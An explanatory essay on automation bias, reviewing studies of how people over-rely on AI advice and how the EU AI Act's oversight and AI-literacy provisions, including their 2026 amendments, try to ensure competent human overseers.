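AI doesn't always get in the way of learning. The customer-support workers who had followed their tool's suggestions closely were still faster when it was down. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested teaching more directly, with 336 medical students in China who learned to judge whether lumps in lung scans were cancerous. All of them attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop. In the workshop, half the students used scans on which an AI system had outlined the lumps, measured them and estimated the chance of cancer. The students then judged 30 new scans, with or without AI help.

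The test was scored from −300 to 300, rewarding confident right answers and penalising confident wrong ones. Among students who took it without AI, those taught with the AI's annotations scored 22 points higher than those with ordinary training. For students with ordinary training, having AI during the test added 60 points. Students who had both the annotations in training and AI during the test scored highest.

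However, students who trained with AI and then worked without it missed more cancers than those with ordinary training, even though their overall accuracy was higher. In a clinic, the missed cancers could outweigh the gain in accuracy. It is also unclear how much of the benefit required AI, because a lecturer explained every annotation, and notes from a good radiologist might have worked as well. The most important factor is probably whether the AI replaces the learner's effort. It gave these students more to learn from, whereas some of the programmers used it to skip the work that would have taught them.

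### Which remedies have worked?

Training with AI made the students less likely to reject its correct answers (under-reliance), but no less likely to accept its wrong ones (over-reliance). He and colleagues found that, among students who had AI during the test, those trained with it rejected 15.5% of its correct answers, compared with 22.8% for those trained without it. The two groups rejected similar shares of its wrong answers, 65.5% and 66.7% respectively.

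Other remedies have had mixed results. In Skitka's study, a lesson on automation errors led students to follow about a third fewer wrong instructions, but a short introduction to prompting didn't protect the consultants from GPT-4's mistakes. Heatmaps halved how often the radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice. The evidence on committing to an answer before seeing the AI's is inconsistent, and doing so gave those radiologists little protection. The radiologists in Agarwal's study did no better on average with the AI's help, even though they could see how confident it was. But they always saw its confidence along with its prediction, so they might have done worse with the prediction alone.

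Another option is to let people experience the system's failures during training. In a simulator experiment with 24 people, published in 2008, Bahner and colleagues found that those who had seen an automated aid fail a few times in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not always enough. This is more promising than a warning, because people see for themselves that the system can be wrong. But a novice who has learned to check a language model's legal argument may still not recognise a mistake in it.

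Hardly any of these trials gave the same remedy to novices and experts, so it is hard to say which group benefits more. The best clue is that heatmaps protected radiologists in one study but not lay people in another. Skitka's students were novices and did benefit from their lesson, but they had accurate gauges to check. Making people look more carefully probably works only if they can recognise what they find.

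### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes the competence of overseers a legal matter. Its main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, which include certain systems used in education, asylum and criminal justice, and AI that serves as a safety component in some products. The Act distinguishes between providers, which develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it in their work.

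The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rules for human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
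- intervene or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone, but the partners shared a screen and had other work to do. Separate checks could be more effective, provided the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

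The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. It doesn't define necessary competence or require a test of it.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems in general, including those that aren't high-risk. It changed in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers explained in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that strict obligations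 didn't suit every organisation and were a burden on smaller firms in particular.

The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This is closer to skill in using AI than to domain expertise. An employee could meet this definition and still not know enough tax law to check a model's tax advice.

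The amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. The law firm Lewis Silkin considers this delay to the high-risk rules the most consequential change (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. As of December 2026, organisations have to support AI literacy, but the Act doesn't yet oblige them to choose competent overseers.

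### Can a law make people better overseers?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people can't do what these policies expect. Requiring oversight may then make matters worse because it makes a faulty system look safe. Green proposed that a public agency should have to show evidence that its planned oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and that the public should have a say in whether to approve it.

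Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias when deployers control many of its causes, including workload, training and the choice of overseers. Providers may just add a notice telling people the bias exists. Skitka's results suggest that would achieve little, since putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference.

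The duty would also be hard to enforce. To show that an overseer relied too much on a system, a regulator would need to know what the right decision was, and one bad decision wouldn't prove a bias. Making overseers aware of automation bias could also lead them to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier want courts and regulators to read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias, and they propose that the technical standards now being written refer to current research on that bias.

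The reply to these critics is that the Act gives deployers a reason to train people and select them carefully, which many might not do otherwise. This is more convincing for Article 26 than for the awareness duty. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong, so the choice of overseer can matter a lot. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right in these cases, so a deployer that hired only such people could still have poor oversight.

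Article 26 will change little if a job title or years of service is enough to show the necessary competence, since years of practice are a weak guide to who catches errors. Testing people is better, and Laux and Ruschemeier mention testing for susceptibility to bias before selection as a common strategy. The tests would also need to cover what people can do without AI, because two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though one has learned far more than the other (Yao, 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*).

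Yao studied competitive programmers who had reached a major university contest where AI is banned. Those whose practice records had shifted most towards signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt, tended to do better without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which had already screened out people who used AI as a substitute for practice. This is plausible, but solving more problems at the first attempt could also mean that a programmer had improved.

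Selecting competent overseers doesn't solve Bainbridge's problem, because they may lose their skills after they are appointed. While the Act was being drafted, the European Parliament warned that people who work alongside AI miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the final law's explanatory text leaves out this explicit warning. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions regular practice without AI, though a strict regulator could treat it as part of the training and support that overseers need.

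The Polish centres show one way to provide it. Their AI-free days kept doctors in practice and made the fall in detection visible. But this kind of monitoring works better for a team than for one person. A hospital would need about 820 of one doctor's colonoscopies from before the change and 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in that doctor's results. The doctors in the study averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital could therefore learn that its doctors were getting worse as a group, but not which of them still had the competence Article 26 requires.
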